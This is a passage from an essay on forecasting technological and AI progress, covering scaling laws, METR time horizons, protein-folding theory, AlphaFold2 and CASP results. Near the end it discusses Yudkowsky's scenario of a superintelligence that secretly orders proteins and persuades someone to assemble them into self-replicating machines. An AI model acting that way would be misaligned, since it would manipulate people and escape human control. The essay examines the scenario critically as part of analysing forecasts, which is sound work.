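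They then tried to predict the years in which advances would come for a larger set of 204 capabilities. A model that used only the past record of each capability did better than one that also included 20 facts about the market, such as the number of competing manufacturers. When the fuller model put the chance of an advance at between 30% and 40%, an advance followed only 10% of the time. So even where a capability improves fairly steadily over decades, it can be very hard to say whether the next improvement will come this year or in three years. That difference can decide whether a forecast such as "by the end of 2030" is right.

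### Scaling laws

The trends so far relate performance to time or to production. A scaling law is a fitted formula that instead relates a model's error to its size, data and computing power. For language models the error is usually the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token of a text. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible token. The lower the probability it assigned to the token that comes next, the larger the penalty. The loss is the average of these penalties.

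Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used formula, which in simpler notation is:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the amount of training text. Researchers find the other numbers by training many models and fitting the curve to their losses. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became, since nobody can predict every next word. The other two terms are the avoidable error, which shrinks as N and D grow. If α and β are both 0.3, for example, a model with ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data has half as much avoidable error. Halving it this way takes a hundred times as much computing power, because the computing power needed for training is proportional to N × D.

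Developers can train small models cheaply and use them to predict the loss of one that would cost far more. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that loss fell predictably as scale increased over many orders of magnitude. But the fitted numbers depend on how carefully researchers do the work. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that model size should grow much faster than the amount of data, and for a while developers trained large models on too little text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that size and data should grow at the same rate.

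Lourie and colleagues show that a scaling law is easy to miss. Before training a model, a developer has to choose settings such as how fast it learns. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings for each model size, the results were too scattered to show any law, but with 256 combinations they found an accurate one. The law describes well-tuned models, and even for those, small errors in the fit grow when someone extends the curve a long way.

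A scaling law also contains no dates. Forecasting the loss of the best model in 2030 requires forecasting how much computing power and data its developer will use, which depends on money, chips and politics. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a safety plan for Google DeepMind, assumes that general capabilities will not make large jumps as long as computing power and research effort increase gradually. It makes no assumption about how fast progress will be in calendar time, because AI systems that help with research might speed it up.

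### From average error to particular tasks

People care less about a language model's loss than about whether it will be able to translate a contract or find a fault in a program, and these abilities are much harder to predict than the loss.

Averages are easier to predict because sudden changes in their parts tend to even out. If a model learns 1,000 skills as it grows, each one suddenly and at a different size, its average score rises smoothly because each skill adds only a tenth of a percentage point. But someone who needs one particular skill sees a score of zero until the model learns it, and the average can't be used to predict which skill will come next.

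In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues drew attention to tasks on which small models did no better than chance but models above a certain size did well. They called such abilities emergent. Many readers concluded that new models might gain abilities without warning.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that much of the suddenness came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose a test asks for a ten-digit answer and gives credit only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time, independently, gets the whole answer right about once in 1,000 attempts. At 80% accuracy per digit, it succeeds 11% of the time, at 95% it succeeds 60%, and at 99% it succeeds 90%. As the score per digit improves gradually, the score for whole answers seems to jump from near zero.

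The jump is still real, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. But a forecaster who scores individual digits can anticipate it. According to Lourie and colleagues, later work found that choosing the measure carefully removes only some of the irregularity.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found that performance on a particular task usually does not follow a predictable curve. On some tasks larger models did worse before they did better, and on others there was no trend. Changing the training text or the details of the test could make a regular pattern disappear. The paper cites a finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. These results came from existing models and curve-fitting methods, so better methods might forecast performance more reliably.

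*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) forecasts performance without assuming that every task follows the same type of curve. It trains a neural network on the records of many openly available models, so that the network learns how progress on a task typically looks. On 66 tasks, its predictions of a model's accuracy were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. It also worked for tasks and model families outside its training data. However, it needs a model's earlier scores on a task to predict later ones.

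It is also hard to know where a rising curve will level off. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) argues from theory that each task has a maximum reliability, set by the mixture of tasks from which the training data come, and that larger models approach this maximum without passing it. If so, models that have climbed from 40% to 80% on a task may level off at 85%, and extending the trend to 100% would be wrong. The argument does not show how much a developer could raise the limit by changing the mixture.

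### METR's time horizon

METR, a research organisation in California, runs the most closely watched attempt to extrapolate AI capabilities. It measures how long a task AI systems can handle, rather than predicting whether they will manage a particular task. METR times skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, gives the same tasks to an AI system, and fits a curve for how the system's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The system's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long skilled people take, at which it succeeds half the time. For example, a system with a one-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

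METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released March 2023), 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). METR later corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The growth is roughly exponential, but the doubling time depends on the period fitted. It is 89 days for models released since 2024, 131 days for models since 2023, and about 200 days for the whole series since 2019.

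Doubling times of 200 days and 89 days both come from trends in the same data, but they lead to very different forecasts. Suppose the best system has a horizon of five hours today. If that horizon doubles every 200 days, in two years it will be about 63 hours, or a week and a half of full-time work. If it doubles every 89 days, it will be almost 1,500 hours, or about nine months of full-time work.

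Farmer and Lafond found that cost forecasts improved with more years of data, which favours using the whole series. But a longer record helps only if the underlying rate has stayed the same, and here it seems to have changed. In March 2025 METR published a doubling time of about seven months. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of one hour, that rate gives 3.3 hours a year later. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours. Progress continued, as the older trend implied, but was much faster. The result favours the faster trend, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 89-day doubling time comes from a fit that already included most of that year.

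*BRIDGE* (2026) partly checks METR's result with a different method. It uses AI models' performance on tasks to estimate how long those tasks would take people, without timing anyone on the new tasks. It finds that the horizon doubles about every six months, close to METR's figure for the whole series, and that the leading models of 2025 managed tasks that would take people roughly one to two and a half hours.

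Some of the apparent acceleration may come from a change in the test. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven systems that METR had measured with both the first version of its test and the revised one. One doubling on the old scale corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new scale, so the same systems seem to improve faster on the new version. Seven systems are too few to be sure of the size of this effect, but combining old and new results in one trend line may make progress seem to accelerate more than it did.

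Costa also tried to connect time horizons to scaling laws, but only seven of the 62 AI systems in his sample had both a published estimate of the computing power used in training and a METR horizon. The companies with the strongest models mostly do not reveal how much computing power they use. This makes it very hard for outsiders to tell whether longer horizons come from larger training runs, better methods or something else, which in turn makes it hard to judge what would happen if spending slowed.

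The bigger problem now is that the test has become too easy. To find the task length at which a system fails half the time, METR needs a sufficient number of tasks that the system can't complete. In May 2026 it put the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, and warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. We therefore cannot tell from METR's test whether the trend has since continued, sped up or slowed down. Longer tasks would help, but METR would have to find skilled people willing to spend days or weeks on each one.

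### Predicting past the end of the record

Other researchers are looking for ways to measure models that have become too capable for existing tests. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a method in which judges compare the answers of two models, and older models of known ability are used to calibrate the scale. The method is meant to predict the abilities of models that appear six months later. It kept working for models stronger than any in the calibration set, but it underestimated how good the reasoning models of early 2025 were at mathematics. Nothing about the calibration models had indicated that mathematical ability would rise so sharply when developers trained models in a new way, to work through a problem at length before answering.

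A new training method is the kind of invention that Popper said nobody could foresee. Trend forecasters can reply that their error margins include such surprises, since the 53 technologies in Farmer and Lafond's test also changed trend. This is a good reply for costs, because Farmer and Lafond could check the margins against thousands of past forecasts. Nobody has a comparable record for AI capabilities. The time-horizon series covers only about seven years, and most of the measurements Costa collected come from METR. A forecaster who uses error margins from the costs of chemicals and solar panels assumes that AI progress is about as steady as the changes in those costs.

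Trends are least useful for tasks that no machine has begun to perform, because it is almost impossible to tell from scores near zero when they will start to rise or how fast. For example, o3 solved most of the ARC-AGI puzzles in December 2024, but a straight line through language models' scores from 2020 and from earlier in 2024 would not have reached 100% until about 2100.

It is even harder to predict the date of the first computer-designed molecular machine that can copy itself, because there is no series of partial successes to extrapolate. Forecasters could use trends in computer speed and in the length of time that simulations can cover, but they would need an argument about how much speed or simulated time the design requires. The early calculations for Moon rockets supplied such an argument, but no one has done the equivalent for designing molecular machines. Protein structure prediction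 was easier to forecast, because CASP had been publishing scores for it since 1994.

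## Why protein folding looked out of reach, and how AlphaFold predicted structures

Twenty-five years before the CASP blind tests began in 1994, the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal presented a calculation that seemed to show that computers could not predict protein structures. His talk, *HOW TO FOLD GRACIOUSLY* (Levinthal, 1969), was about how a chain of amino acids finds its final shape among all the shapes it could take.

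### Too many shapes to try

In a simple version of the calculation, a chain has 100 units, and each unit can take three positions relative to the one before it. The chain then has 3¹⁰⁰ possible shapes, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. If it tried 10¹³ shapes every second, it would need about 5 × 10³⁴ seconds to try them all. That is more than 10²⁷ years, and the universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old.

Other assumptions give even larger numbers. Levinthal counted about 10³⁰⁰ shapes for a chain of 150 amino acids. Karplus (1997) assumed 10⁷⁰ shapes for a chain of 100 and got a folding time of about 10⁵² years. But according to *Life in Phases*, real folding times range from microseconds for small proteins to hours for some large ones.

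Since proteins do fold, Levinthal concluded that they do not search at random. He suggested that neighbouring parts of the chain quickly form small pieces of structure, which then guide the rest. Karplus mentions a comparison between a protein without such guidance and a ball on a flat golf course with a single hole. The ball would reach the hole much sooner if the course sloped towards it.

*Levinthal's paradox* (Zwanzig, Szabo and Bagchi, 1992) showed that a small energy penalty for wrong positions is enough to let a chain fold quickly. Suppose that each wrong position in the chain of 100 units raises a unit's energy by 2kT, where kT is roughly the energy of random thermal motion. By statistical physics, each wrong position is then e⁻², or 0.135, times as likely as the right one. Each unit has two wrong positions, so it is right 1/(1 + 2 × 0.135) = 79% of the time, instead of 33%. The chance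 that all 100 units are right at once rises from 1 in 5 × 10⁴⁷ to about 1 in 2.5 × 10¹⁰. At 10¹³ shapes a second, the chain finds the right one in a few thousandths of a second.

This version treats the units as independent and assumes that each one's local preference points towards the final shape, which is only partly true of real proteins. Ivankov and Finkelstein (2020) review more realistic explanations in *Solution of Levinthal's Paradox and a Physical Theory of Protein Folding Times*. In one of them, a folded region grows from a seed, much as a crystal does, and only the units on its surface are unstable. For a chain of L units, the surface grows in proportion to L^(2/3), so the logarithm of the folding time grows with L^(2/3) rather than L. For 100 units, the theory gives a wide range of times, from about half a millisecond to twelve days, but all are far shorter than 10²⁷ years.

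Levinthal's calculation was always weak as an argument about computers, because it rules out only the method of trying every shape. A list of 100 names has about 10¹⁵⁸ possible orders, but a computer can alphabetize it with fewer than 600 comparisons. To show that computing a protein's shape is hard, someone would have to show that no such shortcut exists.

### The proofs of 1998

Complexity theorists came close to showing this for a toy protein. In the HP model, which Ken Dill introduced in 1985, every amino acid is either H, which avoids water, or P, which does not. The chain lies on a grid, with each amino acid on its own point and consecutive ones side by side. A shape's score is the number of pairs of Hs that are adjacent on the grid but not in the chain. The best shape has the highest score, a rule that imitates the way real proteins bury their water-avoiding parts.

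The four-unit chain HPPH, for example, scores 0 when it is straight and 1 when it bends into a U, because the bend brings the two Hs together. A chain this short has few enough shapes to check by hand. But on a flat grid, each extra unit multiplies the number of shapes by about 2.6, so checking them all soon becomes impractical.

In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding the best shape for an HP chain on a three-dimensional grid is NP-hard, and Pierluigi Crescenzi and colleagues proved the same for a flat grid. Berger and Leighton started from a version of bin packing, the problem of deciding whether objects of given sizes fit into a given number of bins. They showed how to turn any such problem into a chain whose Hs can form a perfect cube only if the problem has a solution. A program that quickly folded every HP chain would therefore quickly solve every bin-packing problem,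 and specialists doubt that any program can.

Some experts thought results of this kind applied to real proteins. Karplus, a pioneer of computer simulations of molecules, called an earlier one the "ultimate statement of the paradox". But John Moult, who proved a similar theorem with Ron Unger in 1993, evidently saw no reason to give up on prediction, since he helped found CASP a year later.

He was right not to, because the theorems are about worst cases. A natural chain that encoded a hard puzzle would tend to get stuck in wrong shapes, and an organism that depended on it would do badly. The theorems also concern the exact best score on a grid, while a biologist would be satisfied with a shape accurate to within an ångström or two.

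Accepting an approximate answer does not always remove the difficulty, though. In 1996 William Hart and Sorin Istrail found a fast method that always achieves at least three-eighths of the best possible score on a three-dimensional grid. But a shape with that score may look nothing like the best one, so the guarantee is of little use to a biologist.

A more basic problem with using the theorems to argue against prediction is that the same argument would imply that proteins cannot fold as quickly as they do. If finding the final shape took an astronomical number of steps, a real chain could not reach it in seconds either. Since real chains do reach it, a computer that accurately simulated the motion of all their atoms would reach it too, in a number of steps proportional to the folding time.

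The success of machine learning on proteins does not imply that P = NP, the claim that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. A program can predict the shapes of natural proteins and still do badly on the chains in Berger and Leighton's proof. *The Role of Chemistry Across Disciplines From Humanities to Life Sciences* raises the possibility that this success is a sign that P = NP, but considers it more likely that real folding is not one of these hard problems.

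### Following every atom

The most direct way to predict a structure is to simulate the physics. The computer calculates the forces on every atom, moves the atoms a tiny distance, and repeats. Atoms vibrate so fast that each step can cover only about two millionths of a nanosecond, so simulating one microsecond takes about 500 million steps.

In 1998 Yong Duan and Peter Kollman simulated one microsecond of the motion of a 36-unit piece of the protein villin, surrounded by about 3,000 water molecules. The simulation took months on a supercomputer. The chain briefly resembled the known structure but did not fold completely. At the same speed, simulating one second would have taken hundreds of thousands of years.

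The private laboratory D. E. Shaw Research then built a computer called Anton, with chips designed only for such simulations. In 2011 its scientists reported simulations of twelve small proteins of 10 to 80 amino acids. The chains folded and unfolded more than 400 times in total, and nearly all of them reached shapes close to the measured ones. So the equations were good enough, at least for these proteins. But the researchers had picked proteins that fold unusually fast, and many others are several times as long and fold thousands of times more slowly.

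Between 1998 and 2010, the longest simulations of this kind grew from a microsecond to a millisecond, doubling about every 14 months. At that pace, they would have reached one second around 2022 and one hour around 2036. So anyone who believed that prediction required simulation had good reason to expect a long wait for the slower proteins.

Even Levinthal (1968) did not rely on physics alone in the computer system he described for building protein models. The program adjusted a model's shape until its energy stopped falling, but it could reach only the nearest low point. The investigator therefore pushed and pulled parts of the model on the screen by hand to try different folding steps, supplying knowledge that the energy calculation lacked. Researchers used the system to obtain a plausible structure for the protein cytochrome c that agreed with all its known chemical interactions.

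### What related proteins reveal

Later programs got such knowledge from two sources. One was the archive of measured structures. A protein's sequence evolves much faster than its shape, so two related proteins usually fold alike even if most of their amino acids differ. If a laboratory has measured the structure of one, a program can use that structure as a template for the other.

The other source was the sequences of related proteins, which are useful even when nobody has measured any of their shapes. Suppose positions 20 and 75 touch in the folded protein, and there is room for a large amino acid at only one of them. If a mutation puts a large one at position 20, the protein works better with a small one at position 75. Now suppose that among 1,000 related proteins, 500 have a large amino acid at position 20 and 500 have one at position 75. If the two positions varied independently, about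 250 proteins would have large ones at both. If only 30 do, the positions probably touch.

In practice, two positions can change together without touching. If position 20 touches 75 and 75 touches 130, then 20 and 130 will also tend to change together, even if they are far apart. Positions can also appear linked because closely related species inherited many of the same amino acids. From about 2011, researchers had methods that separated direct from indirect connections fairly well when they had enough sequences, and cheap DNA sequencing kept supplying more.

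Correctly identifying a few dozen pairs of touching positions rules out nearly all the shapes Levinthal counted. Evolution has in effect tested huge numbers of variants of each protein, and the surviving sequences record the results.

### How AlphaFold2 works

AlphaFold2 combines both sources in a neural network. It first searches large databases for sequences related to that of the protein whose structure it has to predict. AlphaFold2 then lines these sequences up so that it can compare matching positions, as The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* explains. It also looks for measured structures to use as templates, but it can work without them.

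The network builds two tables of numbers from this material. One has a row for each sequence and a column for each position. The other has an entry for every pair of positions, so a protein of 300 amino acids has 90,000 entries. Each entry comes to represent how the two amino acids are placed relative to each other.

Both tables then pass through 48 blocks of the network. Each block uses attention, as language models do, but applies it along the rows and columns of the aligned sequences. When positions change together across the sequences, the block updates the corresponding entries in the pair table, and the pair table influences which positions exchange information.

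The blocks also compare positions three at a time. If position 10 is 6 ångströms from position 50, and position 50 is 6 ångströms from position 90, then positions 10 and 90 can't be more than 12 ångströms apart. The designers arranged the connections so that the entry for each pair takes in information from the other two sides of every triangle it belongs to. The network learned how to use this information during training, and the designers did not program the distance rule themselves.

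Another part of the network converts the tables into coordinates. It treats the backbone of each amino acid as a small rigid piece that can move and turn freely. All the pieces start at the same point, and the network moves and turns them into place over eight rounds. It also calculates the angles of the side chains, the groups of atoms that stick out from the backbone. The pieces can pass through one another, which the parts of a real chain cannot do, so their movements do not show how a real protein folds. The program then feeds the result back into the network and normally repeats the process three times.

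Along with the structure, AlphaFold2 gives a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each amino acid. During training, it learned to estimate how well its prediction would match the measured distances between nearby atoms. Scores above 90 indicate high accuracy. Scores below 50 often mean that the amino acid is in a stretch of the protein with no fixed shape.

Google DeepMind had an early version of the network predict structures for about 350,000 sequences whose structures nobody had measured, then added the higher-confidence parts of these predictions to the measured structures used for training. Brothers Judd Blog's *THERE'LL BE TIME ENOUGH FOR COUNTING* (2025) reprints part of an interview in which John Jumper, who led the work, gives much of the credit to an early prototype. The prototype's predictions were wrong, but it produced them so quickly that the team could try adventurous ideas.

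Once AlphaFold has the aligned sequences, it predicts the structure of a protein of ordinary size in about a minute on one graphics processor, without searching through possible shapes. The time does not depend on whether the protein itself folds in a millisecond or an hour. The program has a fixed number of layers, so it could hardly solve NP-hard problems in general. Its success suggests that for most natural proteins, the related sequences contain enough information to make a long search unnecessary.

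### CASP14 and the value of the databases

CASP's main score, GDT_TS, is the average of the percentages of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions, after independent assessors have aligned the predicted and measured structures as closely as possible. A prediction with percentages of 70, 90, 100 and 100 scores 90, which people in the field informally regard as comparable to a laboratory measurement.

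At CASP14 in 2020, AlphaFold2 had a median GDT_TS of 92.4 and made the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets. On the hardest targets, for which the archive held no useful template, its median was 87.0. One prediction helped to solve a structure that Andrei Lupas, a biologist in Tübingen, had been unable to work out from his X-ray data for about ten years. The structure was not in the archive, so AlphaFold2 could not have copied it from there.

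The program still needs the databases, however. DeepMind found that its accuracy drops sharply when it has fewer than about 30 related sequences, while more than 100 add little. In a recent test of other systems, *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026), 12 AI agents that write and run their own code predicted structures from CASP16, the round held in 2024, without using any specialised neural network. The best agent also did much better with databases of sequences and structures, with an average GDT_TS of 56.9, compared with 24.1 without them, a level at which the overall shape is usually wrong.

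Zheng concludes that people have underestimated these agents. That is reasonable for targets with close relatives in the archive, where the agents did nearly as well as AlphaFold 3. For targets with no match, their average score was less than half of AlphaFold 3's. Using standard physics-based energy calculations to choose between an agent's two attempts at the same protein was barely better than choosing at random.

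### Structure prediction since 2020

In CASP16, for every separately folding section of a protein, at least one group found the right overall fold. But the average hardly improved, and *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* describes the progress on single proteins since 2022 as "very subtle". According to the website of the latest round, CASP (2026), the 2024 results suggest a "performance plateau".

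In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, their overview of CASP16, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026) argue that scores for most single proteins have stopped rising because they can't go much higher. Measurements also contain errors, and in three cases comparing the experimental structure with the predictions suggested improvements to it. Scores in other tasks have also more or less stopped rising, although they are well below that limit.

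| Task in CASP16 | Result | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Single proteins | Almost no gain since 2022, with typical best scores above 90 | Errors in the measurements; size, for the weaker predictions |
| Several proteins joined together | Average score of about 0.8 out of 1 for which amino acids touch; little gain since 2022 | Some contact surfaces have left little trace in evolution |
| Antibodies attached to their targets | The most successful group did poorly on 3 of 8 | The two partners did not evolve together |
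| Drug-like molecules attached to proteins | AlphaFold 3 came within about 1 ångström roughly half the time | Few similar examples for new kinds of molecule |
| RNA | Almost all predictions poor if no related structure was known | Far fewer measured structures |
| Molecules with several distinct shapes | High accuracy for a previously unknown shape in 1 of 10 targets | Few known examples of alternative shapes |

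Even for single proteins, measurement error does not explain every low score. The best prediction scored below 90 for 21 of the 54 units the assessors evaluated, and all but three of those came from targets of 500 or more amino acids. Large proteins are therefore still difficult to predict, though the number of bad predictions keeps falling.

An immune system makes new antibodies within weeks of an infection, so there is no evolutionary record of an antibody and its target changing to match each other over millions of years. The group that did best on antibodies used an older, physics-based method to generate many possible arrangements, then refined them with versions of AlphaFold. The best group on RNA, a chain molecule related to DNA, also combined the two approaches.

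Results for RNA offer evidence about why AlphaFold2 succeeded. Similar neural networks have so far predicted RNA structures no better than traditional methods. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main reason is the lack of training data, since laboratories published only 116 structures consisting purely of RNA in 2024. They admit that RNA may also be inherently harder to predict, because its nucleotides interact differently from amino acids. Measuring more RNA structures would solve the problem only if the first explanation is right.

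Drug designers also want to know how tightly a molecule binds, and the predictions of this were poor. The predicted rankings had a Kendall's τ correlation of 0.42 with the measured ones, which means that about 71% of pairs of molecules were in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The organisers then gave the entrants the measured structures and let them try again, but the rankings did not improve, so these methods could not predict binding strength well even when given the structure.

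The next round, CASP17, concentrated on the weak spots. Its organisers asked for predictions of antibodies, drug-like molecules, RNA and DNA, proteins with several shapes, very large proteins and proteins with few known relatives. Predictions closed in September 2026, and the conference opened in Rome on 30 November. That day, the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin had won several first places. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026) lists the team as first in single proteins, antibody complexes and protein complexes overall. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs side by side and selects from their results.

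The winning team's supercomputer centre supplied this information, which consists of rankings. A first place shows only that the other groups did worse. Whether the plateau has ended depends on how close the winning predictions came to the measured structures, especially for antibodies, where there was the most room for improvement.

### Folding pathways and moving proteins

CASP17 has no category for predicting folding pathways. Experiments usually observe a chain only indirectly while it folds, so there is no large archive of pathways for training a network and no simple way to score a predicted pathway. The explanations of Levinthal's paradox account for why folding is fast in general, but not for which route a given protein takes. Pathfinder's mixed results are typical of pathway prediction today.

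Researchers have made more progress in predicting the different shapes that a folded protein takes as it works, but still not much. One CASP16 challenge concerned a flexible link of just six amino acids between two parts of a bacterial protein. Entrants could submit up to 1,000 shapes, with an estimate of how often each occurs. None of the 35 submissions came close to matching both kinds of measurement the assessors used.

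Learned simulators are the most promising approach. In 2025, Microsoft researchers published BioEmu, a neural network that takes a protein's sequence and generates thousands of possible shapes an hour on one graphics processor. It is designed to produce each shape as often as the real protein takes it. Its training data included structures predicted by AlphaFold2, about 500,000 measurements of protein stability, and slower physical simulations covering more than 200 milliseconds of protein motion.

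On the proteins its developers tested, BioEmu's estimates of the energy difference between shapes were typically off by about 1 kilocalorie per mole. At room temperature, an error of that size changes the estimated ratio between two shapes by a factor of about five. BioEmu generates each shape independently of the others, so a biologist can learn from it that a half-folded shape exists and roughly how common it is, but not which shape comes before it or how long the change takes.

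### Designing new proteins

Protein design began to succeed well before AlphaFold2. In 2003 Brian Kuhlman, David Baker and colleagues at the University of Washington designed Top7, a protein of 93 amino acids with a fold that nobody had seen in nature, and its measured structure closely matched the design. Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Jumper and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. By then Baker's laboratory was designing proteins with neural networks, some of which worked much like image generators.

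General-purpose language models have recently begun to design proteins too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that the company's models can design new proteins using only reasoning and ordinary code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of attaching to five targets, though specialised programs had helped to supply the sequences and choose the candidates.

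OpenAI also says that predicting a complete protein structure remains a clear weakness of these models. That fits Zheng's results. A designer can choose an easy shape, which a predictor cannot do. Training can reduce this weakness. In *RumiFold*, Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) taught a chat model to predict structures from its own internal representations. The model became about as accurate as SimpleFold, a specialised program with a simpler architecture than AlphaFold2's.

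Attaching to a target is one of the easier functions to design into a new protein. An enzyme has to hold several atoms in exactly the right places while a reaction rearranges them, and often has to change shape during the reaction. Designers have made working enzymes, but most have been much slower than natural ones, and laboratories usually still have to make and test many candidates to find a good one.

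## Whether AlphaFold's success could have been foreseen, and what it implies

AlQuraishi was among the people best placed to foresee AlphaFold2. He competed at CASP13 in 2018, where the first AlphaFold came top, and wrote down what he expected next.

### What an expert expected in 2018

In *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), AlQuraishi tracked the best group's average GDT_TS on the hardest targets, those without a useful template. This average barely moved for about ten years before CASP10 in 2012. It then began to rise as groups learned to compare related sequences, and in 2018 the first AlphaFold raised it by nearly twice as much as a typical recent round had. AlQuraishi calculated that the average would reach about 85 in 2022 if that pace continued.

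AlQuraishi thought some people had left the meeting too optimistic. He saw "no real reason to believe" that the progress would continue without new ideas. Laboratories were not publishing new structures any faster, so waiting for more data would not help. Part of the leap also looked like a one-off. Jinbo Xu's group had predicted the distances between amino acids, which are more informative than a list of which ones touch, but used a simple method to turn them into a shape. Yang Zhang's group had a powerful method for building shapes but gave it only the list of contacts. AlphaFold in effect combined both advantages, so it may only have brought forward what the field would have achieved by the next round anyway.

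He later summed up his forecast as a median GDT_TS between 70 and 90 in 2022, with scores above 90 for most targets only in the late 2020s. He published the late-2020s prediction only after it had failed, in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, so nobody can check it against an earlier text. His account is probably true, since people rarely claim to have made mistakes they didn't make.

| Measure | Forecast from 2018 | AlphaFold2 in 2020 |
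|---|---|---|
| GDT_TS on the hardest targets | Average of about 85 in 2022, if the pace held | Median of 87.0 |
| Median GDT_TS on all targets | 70 to 90 in 2022, above 90 in the late 2020s | 92.4 |
| Median error in the position of the backbone | 4 ångströms in 2022 | 1.6 ångströms |

Extending the trend line would have predicted the level AlphaFold reached, but two years later than it happened. That forecast would have been better than that of AlQuraishi, who doubted that the trend would continue. But this works only if the line starts around 2012. A line fitted to the ten years before that would have predicted almost no progress.

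Nearly all of the surprising improvement in the 2020 round of CASP came on proteins for which no similar structure was available. For each round, the organisers plot the score of the best prediction for every target against the target's difficulty and draw a trend line through the points. According to Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, the line for 2018 stayed above 60 even for the most difficult targets, and a score above 60 usually means that the overall fold is right. The line for 2020 starts at about 95 for the easiest targets and falls only to about 85 for the hardest. Earlier lines had already started near 90, so easy targets had little room for improvement.

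AlQuraishi's forecast was quite accurate for every group except DeepMind. The second-best group in 2020 was roughly on track to reach the 4 ångströms he had predicted by 2022. He had predicted the field's steady progress but missed one team's new design, which is roughly what Popper would have expected. Even after hearing, shortly before the results came out, that DeepMind would declare the problem solved, AlQuraishi guessed a median score of only about 80.

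His explanation is that structure prediction was a scientific problem, so nobody could tell how long it would take to find the missing idea. The modest cost of training AlphaFold2 supports him. The blogger couteiral, who reviewed the AlphaFold2 paper before publication, estimates that training took about 50,000 hours of graphics-processor time, or about $80,000 at 2026 prices. That leaves out salaries and failed experiments, but many laboratories could have afforded the training if they had known what to train. A forecaster tracking computing budgets would therefore have had little warning.

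Other accounts describe a larger surprise. In its announcement of the result, DeepMind (2020) quoted the Nobel laureate Venki Ramakrishnan as saying that it came "decades before many people in the field would have predicted". He did not say who these people were, and a tribute in a company's announcement is weak evidence of what anyone had forecast. AlQuraishi had a date in mind, and it was wrong by less than a decade.

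### A forecast that was too confident

A year after AlphaFold2's success, forecasters made the opposite mistake. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, 127 people answered *Will an Alphabet company win the general category for protein structure prediction* (2021). Together they gave a 90% chance that a company owned by Alphabet, the parent of Google and DeepMind, would win at CASP15 in 2022, but none did.

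The Decoder's *CASP15* reports that DeepMind did not enter the 2022 competition, but nobody had overtaken AlphaFold. DeepMind had published the program's code in 2021, and the most successful entrants had built AlphaFold into their own systems. The forecasters correctly predicted which technology would win but wrongly expected DeepMind to enter.

In an essay on Metaculus, one forecaster anticipated this, giving Alphabet a 40% chance of winning and explaining that most of the uncertainty was about whether it would compete at all. DeepMind had already had its publicity, and a new sister company was turning to drug discovery, for which another win at CASP might be of little use. The forecaster put the chance of an entry at about 50%, which implies that an entry would have about an 80% chance of winning. Since a company cannot win without entering, the crowd's 90% forecast required at least a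 90% chance that Alphabet would enter, and little in its behaviour justified that.

This miss alone does not show that the crowd was badly calibrated, since forecasts made with 90% confidence should be wrong one time in ten. But the overlooked step was easy to see.

### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky draws a much broader lesson from AlphaFold2. In a 2008 chapter on the dangers of AI, he imagined a superintelligence that solves protein folding well enough to design proteins for particular chemical jobs. It orders the proteins from commercial laboratories and persuades somebody to mix them, and they form a crude molecular machine that builds better machines. Yudkowsky recalls that people disputed this at the time and asked how he knew folding was solvable. He says he himself considered structure prediction the hardest or least likely step in the scenario.

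He now uses AlphaFold2 against people who doubt the later steps. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In 2008 a sceptic could argue that not even a superintelligence would predict how proteins fold, because the result depends on many weak forces in delicate balance and on a series of unstable intermediate shapes.
2. AlphaFold2 then predicted the structures of natural proteins, though it was far less capable than a superintelligence.
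3. So this way of reasoning led to a false conclusion.
4. Sceptics now reason in the same way about computer-designed molecular machines.
5. So their reasoning should not persuade anyone that such machines are impossible.

The argument removes a reason for saying the machines will never exist, but it doesn't show that they are possible. People who summarize it in one line tend to lose this distinction, and Yudkowsky's tone sometimes encourages them to.

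Even the modest version needs care at the third step. A way of reasoning that has led to one false conclusion can still be right most of the time. This one leads to the correct conclusion, for example, that the weather a year ahead can't be predicted.

Small errors grow in the atmosphere, but a protein chain can start from an enormous number of different shapes and still fold into the same one, so a program can predict the final shape without getting the intermediate steps right. The argument from delicate balance therefore fails for systems that converge on one result, though it may well hold for others. A sceptic about molecular machines would have to show that small errors grow in them too, which is hard to do in general because a designer can look for parts that converge especially reliably.

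### What people doubted before AlphaFold

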